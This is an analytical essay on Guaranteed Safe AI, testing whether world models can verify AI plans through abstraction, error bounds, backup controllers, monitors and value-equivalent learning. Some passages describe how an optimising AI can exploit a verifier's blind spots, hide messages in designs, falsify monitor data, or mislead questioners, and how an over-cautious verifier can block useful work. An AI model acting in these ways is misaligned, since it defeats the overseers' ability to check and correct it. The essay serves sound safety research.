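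The first model tracks only the heater and the tank. In it, the heater can come on after the tank drains, which violates the specification. But in the real controller, the lock-out is still set after the tank drains, so the heater can't come on. The tool therefore adds the lock-out to the model. These three variables have eight possible combinations. The controller can reach only four, and the heater is never on with an empty tank in any of those four. This completes the proof without adding the other 17 variables to the model.

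The method can also handle much larger systems. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* reports tests on a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches. Each latch stores one bit, so the circuit has, in principle, more than 10¹⁵⁰ states.

A common way to build the coarse model is to hide the variables that seem not to affect the property, as *Detecting Spurious Counterexamples Efficiently in Abstract Model Checking* (2011) explains. But hiding irrelevant latches doesn't make the model much smaller if the property depends on most of the latches, as Jain, Kroening and colleagues point out in *Word Level Predicate Abstraction and Refinement for Verifying RTL Verilog*.

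A chain of twenty relays, all initially off, shows how this can happen. The first can never turn on, and each of the others can turn on only if the one before it is on. Harm occurs if the last relay turns on. If the model leaves out the nineteenth relay, it must treat that relay as possibly on, so the last one might turn on too. The tool adds the nineteenth relay, then has the same problem with the eighteenth, and so on back to the first, until the model contains all twenty.

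Jain and colleagues propose tracking statements about the variables instead of the variables themselves, a technique called predicate abstraction. For the relays, the single statement "at least one relay is on" is enough. It is false at the start and never becomes true, because no relay can turn on while all of them are off. The model now has two states instead of about a million, so the proof takes less computation. But to confirm that the statement stays false, the tool has to use the rules for all twenty relays, so someone still had to know how every relay works.

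Removing one false violation may leave others. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) notes that the tool usually has to split several coarse states, and that sequences of other lengths may still lead to an error. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) extends the method to systems that involve chance, again by splitting the merged states that a false violation depends on. For instance, if the specification allows a risk of 0.25, the ten steps in B are a false violation, and separating A from B removes it.

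For a world model, the third step is the hardest. The tool can check whether a violation is real because it has a complete description of the program or circuit, but nobody has such a description of a town or a human body. Engineers would have to check each apparent violation by experiment, or against a more detailed scientific model that someone would first have to build. So the method mainly reduces computation and helps less with learning how the world works.

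Researchers can still use a cautious bound to decide what to study next. Dalrymple's plan includes something similar, according to Kolly and Segerie. If a robot is in a room with a chemistry experiment, the model has to include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion. Without the experiment, the model can generally leave out the microscopic level.

### When the model itself may be wrong

No physical model is certain to be sound. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much a possible error weakens the guarantee. Suppose the verifier proves that an AI's policy meets the specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

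(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, the guarantee is only 0.37. The policy may be much safer than that, but this calculation can't show it.

If the boiler's controller acts once an hour, it takes 8,760 steps in a year. Keeping the risk over that year below one in a million requires ε to be below about one in nine billion. Engineers could support that figure by observing about three million boiler-years without an error, such as a million boilers for three years. Simulated years wouldn't count, because the question is whether the simulation is right. Engineers could also argue for a low error rate from physics or from the design of the valve, but then the guarantee would depend on that argument.

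The formula also assumes that the limit ε applies at each step, given that the model has been right until then. A limit on the average error rate isn't enough. For example, a model can have a 0.001 chance of failing at any particular step and still fail in every run of 1,000 steps, if it fails exactly once per run at a random step.

The result depends on what counts as an error. The model is wrong only when something happens that it did not allow, so a vague forecast is not in itself an error. If the model allows tap temperatures from 35 to 46 degrees and the water reaches 47, the model is wrong, and the formula treats this as a scald even though the water is still within the owners' limit.

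Suppose only one error in a hundred leads to harm. The risk per step is then 0.00001, and the guarantee over 1,000 steps rises from 0.37 to 0.99. But to justify the figure of one in a hundred, the builders have to know what happens after the model has failed, which they can't learn from their model. An error that seems harmless at first may also matter later. If the water reached 47 degrees because the valve has begun to seize, every later forecast may be wrong too.

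Engineers can also verify the AI for a short period and check it again before the next one. Each period of ten steps would have a guarantee of 0.99. But if nothing else changes, the guarantee over a hundred such periods in a row is still 0.37. Shorter periods help only if engineers use new readings at each check to find errors and correct them before they cause harm.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an arrangement in which a simple backup controller can take over from the AI. The verifier only has to show that, for at least the next two steps, the system will stay in a state from which the backup can recover. An error then matters only if it makes the system unrecoverable before the backup takes over. This makes the verifier's task easier, but the engineers still need a reliable model of the backup and of the states it can recover from.

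### Dickson's objections and the reply

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that guarantees of this kind apply at best to simplified, approximate and uncertain representations of the world. One of his examples is the Perseverance lander, which put a rover on Mars. Engineers verified its onboard software, but they had no proof that the physical landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the program. He also argues that a proof about the world would need detailed, complete data about its initial conditions, as well as a model of how it changes.

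*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that a sound over-approximation still supports conclusions about the real world. It adds that the verifier doesn't need complete initial conditions, because it can start from a range that contains the true state and check everything in that range.

Whether this works depends on how the range changes over time. Suppose a thermometer is accurate to within 0.1 degrees. If heat loss halves any difference at each step, the uncertainty after ten steps is about 0.0001 degrees. If the system instead doubles every difference, the uncertainty grows to about 102 degrees, a range that rules out almost nothing. The reply is therefore right about a well-insulated tank but not about the details of next month's weather. The post itself says that the approach is best suited to areas that scientists understand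 well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate.

Its example of a useful simplification comes from a table-tennis robot built by Google DeepMind. According to the post, the robot trained entirely in simulation, and the hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The researchers represented this contact with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people.

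This is evidence that a model can leave out most of the physics of rubber and still be useful, but it doesn't support a guarantee, because a robot can win most of its matches even if the simulation is sometimes badly wrong. The post acknowledges that the three springs have no certified error bound, and suggests relying on monitoring and a backup controller instead. The critic who asked for a demonstration thought monitoring was an excellent idea but said a real guarantee would make it pointless. Monitoring would still be useful, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and a monitor can test whether it is.

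Dickson also takes the programme to promise a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can include probabilities of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on such a promise. The reply is correct about the 2024 paper, but it doesn't answer the objection about simplified models, because a bound of one in a million also depends on the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They point out that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so doesn't make them any more likely to be true.

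They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to check its plans. But the AI needs only one plan that works, while the verifier's model has to cover everything that might go wrong with any plan the verifier approves. They also concede something to Greenblatt, because their evidence that such a model is possible is an AI capable enough to have one.

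## Does limiting what the AI may do reduce what must be predicted?

The fewer kinds of plan the verifier approves, the less its world model has to cover. This is the second half of the restriction claim, under which the model must be accurate only on the outputs that the AI may produce. Here "may produce" can mean everything the AI is able to propose, or only what the verifier approves.

If the boiler's controller can only choose one of fifty temperatures, the range of proposals and the range of approved outputs are both narrow. But if the AI can propose any program for the controller, and the verifier approves only programs that hold the temperature steady, the range of proposals is enormous and only the range of approved outputs is narrow. The world model doesn't have to predict what the refused programs would have done, but it does have to prevent a program that looks up share prices from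 passing as one that holds the temperature steady. So the model must never let the verifier wrongly approve anything the AI can propose, but it has to be informative only about the outputs that people want approved.

### Leaving out advanced physics

Dalrymple's 2023 plan for safe AI relies on refusals of this kind. As Kolly and Segerie explain it, the world model would cover quantum chemistry and everything at larger scales, but no physics more advanced than that. An AI that passed the verifier's check would be very cautious and so unlikely to run risky physics experiments. If a plan might interfere with the experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, the verifier would refuse it, and nobody would need a unified theory of physics to reach that decision. (Dalrymple has since become much more optimistic about alignment, according to Vendrov, in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*,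 a thread of short forum posts, but the argument doesn't depend on whether he still favours the plan.)

The verifier can reject a risky experiment without knowing advanced physics, so the argument isn't circular. It needs only to recognise where its own model stops being reliable. For example, a model of chemistry might be specified as valid only for collisions below a certain energy. The verifier then rejects every plan that it can't prove will stay below that energy. Whoever sets the limit needs enough physics to do so, but doesn't need to know what happens above it.

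This works well for particle collisions, because reaching very high energies takes large, conspicuous equipment. It works less well if there are ways to leave the model's range that nobody has thought of. If some arrangement of ordinary materials had an effect unknown to science, it could cause harm while every quantity in the model stayed within its limits. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* responds by restricting the programme's target to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. The model can therefore leave out physics that humans don't know only if the AI doesn't know it either.

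The 2023 plan includes other limits. Ideally, each agent would work only within one part of its surroundings and respect the boundaries of existing entities, and several policies would have to agree before anything happened, much as aircraft use triple redundancy. Such limits reduce what the AI can cause much more than what the rest of the world can cause. For example, confining the AI to the boiler room doesn't stop a storm from delaying a train and leaving a child alone in the bath.

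### Which program is running?

A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post, whom Greenblatt calls Fabien, applied the plan to a very modest specification. Fabien wants a screen that truthfully shows which Python program is running on his machine. The AI can act on the same machine and might exploit a zero-day to interfere with what he sees.

He asked whether the world model would have to contain every possible zero-day, or whether engineers would have to formally verify all the software and hardware. If they would, he asked whether verified computers are roughly as cheap as ordinary ones. If they aren't, he saw a clear argument against Dalrymple's estimate that the whole project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

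Fabien also considered a simple, cautious model that would output "maybe a zero-day" whenever the AI did anything the model didn't explicitly cover. Another commenter said this was closer to the idea. During training, the developers would reject and penalise any action unless the model assigned a low probability to its being an exploit. The AI should then learn to prefer simpler actions that are easier to verify.

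Suppose the AI has to rename a file. It could use one documented command or write a long program of its own, and either would work. The verifier has a formal description of the command, so it approves the command and refuses the program. After enough penalties, the AI uses the command. The model contains no list of flaws and doesn't show what was wrong with the program, if anything was.

This answers only part of Fabien's question, because the approved command might contain a flaw, meaning a place where the computer behaves differently from its description. Engineers therefore have to verify the commands that the AI may use and whatever those commands rely on. That can be much less than everything on the machine, but it is only slightly less if the commands rely on most of the operating system.

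### Safe states and safe actions

Fabien had assumed that the guarantee would be about the state of the computer. The other possibility is a guarantee about each action. Let s be the state, a an action and δ the risk that the specification allows. A state guarantee requires that

P(harm | s, a) ≤ δ for every action a that is possible in s

An action guarantee requires only that

P(harm | s, a) ≤ δ for the action a that the AI proposes

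The state guarantee fails if the computer contains a flaw that some possible action would exploit, even if nobody ever takes that action. To prove this guarantee, engineers have to show that the computer has no such flaw. To prove the action guarantee, they only have to show that the proposed action is extremely unlikely to exploit one.

Fabien agreed that this seems easier, but he doubted that any foreseeable formal process could do it with few enough false alarms, even after the AI was trained to avoid triggering them. He said he would be surprised if anyone soon used formal methods to get even this simple guarantee for useful AI actions.

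An action guarantee also leaves the dangerous state unchanged. The flaw is still in the computer, where an intruder could use it, and the verifier has to check every later action the AI takes. With a state guarantee, no possible action by anyone would be dangerous.

For some actions, the two guarantees are nearly equivalent. Suppose the AI releases a program that thousands of people will install. The consequences of that action include whatever users and attackers later type into the program, so before approving the release, the verifier has to prove that the program contains no flaw that anyone could exploit through any of those inputs. Checking actions instead of states therefore saves very little work when the AI writes software for other people, though it saves a lot when the AI renames a file.

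### Telling flawed code from sound code

In Greenblatt's version of the example, the AI writes software, and he expected a cautious verifier to reject all of it. Suppose one in a thousand of the AI's programs contains a dangerous flaw, and the model can't distinguish those programs from the rest. Each program then has an estimated risk of one in a thousand. If the specification allows a risk of only one in a million, the verifier has to reject every program, including the 999 in every thousand that are harmless.

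He claims that a better model would have to be nearly as intelligent as the AI. This is plausible if the verifier has to judge whatever program it receives, but the verifier can instead demand programs that are easy to judge. If the AI writes 300 of the thousand programs in a restricted style that existing tools can check, and all 300 are sound, the verifier can approve them and refuse the other 700. The refusals include 699 false alarms, but training should shift the AI towards the restricted style.

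The verifier can also require the AI to supply a proof with each program. Checking every line of a proof is usually far easier than finding the proof, so the verifier may need much less ability than the AI. Greenblatt's own example of a useful conventional check was requiring the AI to prove formally that its code has no side channels, which are unintended routes by which information can leak.

Such proofs exist for real software. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* cites seL4, a fully verified microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system), but says such work has so far been highly labour-intensive. A proof also covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. Greenblatt's rejoinder is therefore too strong as a claim about all code, but it still applies to code whose safety depends on something nobody has managed to state formally.

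### Doing nothing

A verifier that refuses more makes fewer dangerous mistakes but blocks more useful work. The commenter who proposed the penalties acknowledged this, noting that something as inert as a sponge would suffice if safety were the only demand.

Readers have disputed how much useful work a restricted AI could do. In a later review of the 2023 plan, posted under Kolly and Segerie's explanation, one reader found it quite implausible that anyone could use the approach to build and run a provably safe robot factory. The reviewer considered such a factory close to the minimum that would make AI useful, and asked whether the plan would allow household robots at all. Another reader understood the programme to be aiming for about 5% of the economic value of an unrestricted AI. This reader doubted that such a small share would attract developers, and expected the plan to need worldwide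 enforcement.

In an online discussion of the 2024 paper, a critic expected that a sufficiently cautious AI would be paralysed. It might do nothing, or it might keep the world on whichever single path looked least harmful. A defender agreed that doing nothing is the most likely way for the programme to fail, but thought people could specify some valuable tasks without causing paralysis. In the defender's example, robots install solar panels without damaging animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and talk to people only from a highly structured script.

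Limiting the robot to a script can reduce what a model has to predict. If the robot can say only twenty approved sentences, engineers can study how people respond to each one, and the model doesn't need a general account of persuasion. But the model still needs to cover roofs, wiring and animals. A rule against disturbing nests is useful only if the robot can recognise a nest, so the builders may need a very good model of what its cameras show.

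Refusing to act isn't always safe either. If the verifier rejects every boiler setting during a hard frost, the pipes may freeze and burst. The world model therefore has to cover the consequences of doing nothing, and the specification has to define what should happen when every available action is too risky.

### Shorter approvals

The verifier may be able to approve more if each approval covers a shorter period. In the 2023 plan, a high-level policy might run for a week, while the narrow agents it directs might run for a minute. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that the system should shut down or enter a safe mode at the end of each period unless the verifier has approved it again. Shorter periods make each proof easier but leave less time to complete the next one.

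Suppose a flat has its own 300-litre hot-water tank and a 3-kilowatt heater. At full power, the heater warms a full tank by about 4.3 degrees in half an hour. If the water starts at 43 degrees, it can't exceed the owners' limit of 48 in that time, whatever the AI does. To predict this, the model needs the heater's power, the tank's size and a correct temperature reading. It also needs to know that the tank is full, because a half-full tank would warm by 8.6 degrees and could exceed the limit. For that half-hour, it doesn't have to describe the AI's policy, the mixing valve or the residents.

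However, an AI's actions can still have effects after it shuts down. If it sends an email and shuts down a minute later, someone may read the email the next morning. Dalrymple proposes training agents with a reward that becomes negative if they haven't stopped by a deadline. This gives an agent a reason to stop, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already sent. The critic who worried about paralysis asked whether such time limits also remove any guarantee about what happens after the deadline.

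A specification with a deadline misses harms that occur later, unless it also covers the state in which the AI leaves the world. For the tank, it can require the heater to be off and the water to be below 48 degrees at the deadline. For the email, the verifier still has to know how readers might respond, so the deadline removes very little from what it must model.

### A backup and a monitor

A backup controller can make the verifier's task easier still. Let K be the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe, and F(x, a) the set of states that may follow if the AI takes action a in state x. Before each step, the verifier checks that

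F(x, a) is contained in K

The AI can be a black box, because the check doesn't depend on why it chose action a or what it will do later. As before, the verifier looks two steps ahead to give the backup time to take over.

For the tank, the backup cuts power to the heater. If each step lasts a minute, two steps can warm the water by at most 0.3 degrees, so the AI can safely keep heating until the water reaches about 47.7 degrees. Without the backup, and with approvals that last half an hour, the water would have to start at 43.7 degrees or below. The backup therefore gives the AI more freedom and shortens the period the model must predict.

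A backup reduces what the verifier must predict only if there is a safe state to return to and a switch that the AI can't disable. Cutting the power stops a heater from warming the water further, but it doesn't recall a message or delete a copy of a program on someone else's computer. If an action can do irreversible harm in its first step, the verifier still has to predict that harm before approving the action.

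A monitor replaces some of the model's assumptions with measurements. At full power, the full tank warms by 8.6 degrees an hour. If the thermometer shows the water warming faster than this, the tank may not be full, and the backup can take over. The builders then don't have to model every way the tank might lose water. The warning still has to come before the harm, and the readings have to be accurate. On Fabien's machine, an action that falsified the screen might falsify the monitor's data too.

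A cautious model can also make the monitor less useful. Suppose the builders allow for warming of up to 20 degrees an hour, to be safe. A half-full tank warms by about 17 degrees an hour, which is within the model's range, so the monitor raises no alarm. A narrower range would let the monitor detect the missing water but might also cause false alarms. If the monitor checks once a minute and one normal reading in a thousand sets it off, the heater will shut down more than once a day on average.

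Another difficulty with learned models is that designers of modern world models don't typically make them represent safety-relevant meaning explicitly, as the University of York notes. A monitor can compare such a model's forecasts with the readings, but it may have no list of assumptions to check, such as "the tank is full."

### Searching for the model's mistakes

So far we have treated the model's errors as accidents. But if an AI searches for the actions that the model scores highest, those errors can become much more likely to matter, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

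Suppose the boiler's AI earns more reward for hotter water, as long as the model predicts no more than 48 degrees at the tap. The model is right at forty-nine of the fifty settings. At the other, a high setting, it predicts 47.9 degrees, but the water would reach 58. Someone who picked a setting at random would hit this error one time in fifty. The AI will pick that setting every time, unless the model predicts even hotter water at another permitted setting.

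The problem gets worse as the AI considers more plans. Suppose the model's predictions miss a danger in one plan out of every 10,000, and these flawed plans score higher than all the others. They easily can, because leaving out a precaution saves money, and the score includes the saving but not the harm. An AI that considers 100,000 independent plans has a better than 99.99% chance of finding at least one flawed plan, and it will then choose one. The AI therefore almost always carries out a plan that the model is wrong about, even though the model is right about 99.99% of plans.

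Penalties for refused actions can have the same effect. They teach the AI to avoid refusals, which is the same as avoiding harm only if the verifier never approves a harmful action. If the verifier sometimes does, training may favour the harmful actions it misses along with the harmless ones that are easy to check. A sound over-approximation would have no such gaps, but it would have to be sound for every action the AI could find, including strange ones. Learned models are especially vulnerable, because a new policy can lead to situations that were rare or absent in the training data.

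One partial remedy is to search less hard. If the AI picks at random from the best-scoring tenth of its plans, instead of always picking the best one, the chance of choosing a plan with an overlooked danger is at most ten times the original rate. In the example, that limit is one in a thousand, which is far better than near certainty but still too high for owners who tolerate only one in a million. The AI also performs somewhat worse.

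In the discussion of the 2024 paper, the defender suggested penalising outputs that are more complicated than necessary, and any strong bias in how the AI chooses among equally complicated ones. These penalties were meant to stop a malicious system from hiding harmful messages in the details of an engineering design. The critic replied that a system can also manipulate people by leaving information out, and doubted that reducing any simple quantity would guarantee safety unless developers reduced it so far that the AI did nothing useful.

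Limits on the AI's outputs help more directly, because they leave fewer errors to find. If the AI can choose from only fifty settings, engineers can run the water at each one, measure the result and correct the model before the AI takes over. They would have to repeat the tests from time to time, because valves wear and residents change. If the AI can write any program for the controller, engineers can't test every output even once.

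## Can a model be trained to predict only what matters, and be trusted?

Engineers who can't test every output need a model whose predictions also hold for untested outputs. The defenders suggest training such a model only on the safety variables. Similar models already exist in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn high rewards. Many of these systems plan with a learned model of their surroundings, and some of these models learn to predict little besides rewards.

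### Right about one quantity, wrong about the rest

The value of a state is the total reward that a policy can expect to earn from that state onwards. A planner can work it out one step at a time. It takes a function v, which assigns a number to every state, and computes

T v(s) = average of [r + γ × v(next state)]

Here r is the reward for the step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy determines which actions go into the average, and the model determines how likely each next state is.

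*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as value equivalent to the environment if this formula gives the same result with both, for every policy in one chosen set and every function in another. For a world model, the policies are the ones the AI may follow, and the functions describe the safety variables. For example, let the function v be 1 if the water is scalding a resident and 0 otherwise. Without rewards or discounting, the formula then gives the probability of a scald at the next step. Value equivalence is therefore a mathematical version of the restriction claim.

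Suppose that at a certain boiler setting, the tap runs lukewarm with probability 0.5, warm with probability 0.3 and scalding with probability 0.2. A model that gives lukewarm 0.8, warm 0 and scalding 0.2 has the correct chance of scalding water, even though its other two probabilities are wrong. Now suppose the specification also includes the average temperature, and the three kinds of water are at 30, 40 and 60 degrees. The true average is 39 degrees, but the model gives 36. To match both the 0.2 chance of scalding water and the 39-degree average, the model must get all three probabilities right, because no other probabilities give both values.

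Grimm and colleagues proved that, in general, enlarging either set can shrink the collection of acceptable models but never expand it, and that if the sets are large enough, only the true environment remains. Some additions rule out no further models, because a model that is right about two functions is also right about every weighted sum of them. How much a specification restricts the model therefore depends on how many independent quantities it involves, and a long specification may involve only a few.

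With 1,000 states and fifty boiler settings, a complete model is a table of 50 million probabilities. To predict the chance of a scald at the next step correctly, a model only has to match 50,000 numbers, one for each combination of state and setting. This strongly supports the restriction claim, but only for one step. To find the chance of a scald two steps ahead, the planner puts the result of the first calculation back into the formula as a new function. That function depends on whether a child is alone in the bath. After another round, the function may depend on whether a parent is about to answer the phone. Each step can add an intermediate variable that the model has to get right, which is consistent with the mediation objection.

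In some environments, the new functions soon turn out to be weighted sums of a few earlier ones, so looking further ahead adds no new requirements. In others, the requirements may keep growing until the model has to match the environment completely.

Grimm and colleagues later proposed a looser standard in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021). It drops the set of functions and requires only that the model give the correct final values for each policy. A boiler model could meet this standard and be completely wrong about telephones, as long as it gave the right long-run risk of a scald for every permitted policy from every state. The standard defines a good enough model, but engineers still have to find one.

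In the 2020 experiments, agents gathered data by acting at random, learned a model from it and then planned with the model. The tasks were navigating a maze of four rooms, playing a simple game called catch, and balancing a pole on a moving cart. Value-equivalent models generally led to better policies than models trained to fit the observed changes of state, especially when the models had little capacity. A small model trained to fit everything has to fit some things less accurately. Grimm and colleagues proved that such training can miss a perfectly value-equivalent model even when one exists among the models that could have been learned.

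### MuZero's model and unfamiliar plans

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020. It played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level and got the best results of its time on Atari video games. Its predecessor AlphaZero planned with the true rules of each game, but MuZero had to learn a model. That model turns a position into a list of numbers and predicts how the list changes after each move. Training compares the model's predictions with the rewards received, estimates of the value of later positions, and the moves that MuZero's own search preferred, but it doesn't require the list to describe the board.

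*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a model predicts values correctly. The researchers trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. For plans of one or a few steps, the models predicted the rewards of the agents' own behaviour almost perfectly. The errors grew with the length of the plan, even though no plan tested was longer than those used in training.

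The models also did worse on unfamiliar plans. He and colleagues compared the predicted and true rewards for every possible sequence of four actions (eight for the pole). The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also badly wrong about the better policies the same agents learned later.

MuZero still plays well because its search favours moves to which its policy already gives a high probability, and its model predicts those moves best. When He and colleagues removed this preference from the search, planning with the learned model failed completely for the spacecraft and Breakout. For the pole, it worked to some extent, but much less well than planning with the true rules.

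This is a serious problem for a verifier, which has to judge whatever plan the AI proposes. A dangerous plan may be one that nobody carried out while collecting the training data. The verifier could refuse all unfamiliar plans, but then it would refuse many useful ones. He and colleagues caution that their conclusions don't apply directly to other methods, particularly ones that add training objectives.

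They also suggest that models trained to reconstruct what they observe may generalise better when data is scarce, because they learn more from each observation. For example, a thermometer that records the tap temperature once a minute produces 525,600 readings in a year, but there is only one answer for that year to whether the water scalded anyone, and it is nearly always no. A team that only wants to predict scalds may therefore do better if it also trains the model on temperatures.

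Training on values alone can go wrong even in principle. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, proved that MuZero's training objective and similar ones, as researchers normally use them, don't always lead to the correct model or the correct values.

Suppose, for example, that the next state is equally likely to be certainly harmful or certainly harmless, so the risk is 0.5. A model samples its forecast from the probabilities it has learned, and training penalises the squared difference between the forecast state's risk and the actual outcome (1 for harm, 0 for no harm). A model with the right probabilities has an average penalty of 0.5, because half its forecasts miss by 1. A model that always forecasts a state with a risk of 0.4, which never occurs at this point, has an average penalty of 0.26. Training therefore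 favours a model that is wrong about both the states and the risk.

Voelcker and colleagues propose corrections. They also find that models without randomness can predict values accurately, but that well-calibrated models with randomness still have an advantage.

Researchers are still working on both kinds of training. *VPFlow* (2026) trains its model only on the returns from recorded attempts to reach a goal, without requiring it to match the states in between. *TaskSense* (2026) still trains its model to reconstruct images, but adds information about what is relevant to the task before the model compresses them. The stated reason is that models trained only to reconstruct images preserve information whether or not it matters for control.

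Learning to predict can also improve an agent for reasons unrelated to what it predicts. To test for this, *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) trains some agents to predict the observation that came next, and others to predict a real observation from elsewhere in the data. If both groups improved equally at their tasks, the improvement couldn't come from learning how the environment works. The same comparison would be useful for a harm predictor that seems to benefit from training on intermediate variables.

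### What a capable agent must have learned

Some evidence, however, supports the view that competence requires a model of everything. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent can achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps, anyone who can question it can recover a model of its environment from its choices.

Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed probabilities and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state, never acts at random and can get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

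Suppose a valve sticks 30% of the time when the agent opens it. A questioner offers the agent a choice between two goals for 100 openings: the valve sticks at most k times, or it sticks more than k times. The agent shows its choice by its first action. If k is 10, a competent agent chooses "more than 10", and if k is 50, it chooses "at most 50". By trying different values of k, the questioner finds that the choice changes near 30, and so learns that the valve sticks about 30% of the time.

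If P is the true probability of some change of state, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most about 0.08 at a depth of 101 and 0.008 at a depth of 10,001. Making the goals a hundred times longer cuts the maximum error to a tenth. The maximum error shrinks at the same rate for any δ below 1, so even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

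In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The average error of the recovered model still fell at about the predicted rate.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent is only good at goals it must achieve in the next step, no one can infer any individual probability from its choices. Richens and colleagues proved this by constructing an agent that is optimal for such goals whatever the probabilities are. An AI that only pursues one-step goals may therefore be perfectly competent without containing a world model that anyone could recover.

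Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to generalise to a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. This resembles the mediation objection, but it is about general agents, and a model that checks one specification doesn't have to achieve thousands of different goals. The theorem is consistent with the work on value equivalence, where requiring a model to be right about enough different things also leaves only one acceptable model.

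Other results suggest that narrower abilities require only a partial world model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that an agent competent at a fixed distribution of tasks contains such a model, with bounded error. General agents aren't equally good at everything, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) works out which changes of state an agent must model accurately, given the goals it is good at.

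*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and can't see the whole state, provided δ is below one half. Cifuentes also notes that if the goals are only about what the agent can observe, even a perfect agent doesn't need to know the underlying world. So a model might not need to represent what causes thermometer readings if the owners' specification were only about those readings, but the specification is about scalds, which no thermometer detects.

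Richens and colleagues also suggest that if AI systems become capable faster than people can model the world, developers might extract a world model from the AI and use it to check that plans are safe, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose. The extracted model would become more accurate as the AI got better at goals that take many steps, which is when people would need it most.

The theorem is weakest for rare events. If P is one in a million, then at a depth of 101 with δ = 0.2, the error can be about 160 times as large as P. To guarantee an error no larger than P, the agent would have to handle goals with about 2.5 million sub-goals. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes permanent harm, such as a resident's death. An AI that deliberately chose the wrong goals when questioned would produce a false model.

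### The diamond in the vault

Agents in a game receive a score for every move, but nobody keeps such a complete record of harm. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the resulting problem eliciting latent knowledge. Their standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A model that predicts the camera images well may contain information about whether a thief has taken the diamond, but it outputs only images. Those images would still appear to show the diamond in place if the thief put a photograph of it in front of the camera.

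People could train the model to answer the question "Is the diamond there?" by giving it labelled examples. However, they can only label the cases they can check. Two rules fit those labels equally well:

- Answer yes if the diamond is there.
- Answer yes if a person watching the camera would believe that the diamond is there.

In 10,000 cases where people judged correctly, both rules score 100%. They differ when the thief uses a photograph that fools everyone, but in those cases the labels are missing or wrong. Another million examples that people can check wouldn't distinguish the rules. Greenblatt made the same point in the comments on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, arguing that developers can always train a model on the cases they can label, but that this doesn't ensure it identifies the right variable in the others.

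The boiler model has a similar problem if its labels come from residents' complaints, because it may learn to predict complaints instead of scalds. If residents report only four scalds in five, its estimates will be 20% too low on average. The error will be much larger in flats whose residents never complain, and an AI that relied on the model could run dangerously hot water in those flats without breaking the specification.

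Skalse's proposal to train the model directly on the variables that define harm may work for scalds. The owners could pay a nurse to visit a random sample of flats, and train the model on what the nurse finds. This would be expensive, but the model would learn to predict something much closer to actual scalds than complaints are. Random inspections of the vault would also catch many thefts, but not one where the thief replaced the diamond with a fake that no inspector could detect.

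### How far the rules of chess carry

Skalse used chess to argue that a model can be reliable in situations where the AI is not. If an opponent plays a very strange opening, an AI trained only on ordinary ones may play badly. But the rules don't change, so a model that has learned them can still predict what each move does.

This is a good reason to separate the model from the AI, and it applies beyond chess. Even if a new boiler controller has no track record and heats the water in an unusual pattern, the water still heats up in the same way as before.

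Chess is also an unusually favourable case. Everyone can see the board, so every training example has a correct label, and there is no equivalent of the photograph in the vault. A few short rules cover every position, but a learned model could still miss one. Suppose *en passant*, a special pawn capture, is possible in only one position in a thousand. A model that never learned it would be right about the legal moves in 99.9% of positions. But a proof that used this model to show that the AI can't lose within ten moves would miss every line of play in which the opponent wins by capturing *en passant*.

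Developers can check random positions to estimate how often the model is wrong, as Skalse proposed. But if even one in a million of the 590 trillion lines of play contained an error, there would be 590 million faulty lines, and an AI or its opponent might look for them.

Skalse also argued that the space of all policies grows in complexity much faster than the environment does. This isn't true of every environment. With 1,000 states and 50 actions, a policy that depends only on the current state is a table of 1,000 choices. A table showing which state follows each action in each state has 50,000 entries, even if chance plays no part. Policies become more complex than the environment if they can depend on what happened earlier, or if a few short rules generate the environment's table, as in chess. The argument is therefore strong for boilers and pipes, which follow simple physical laws, but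 much weaker for the people who use the water.

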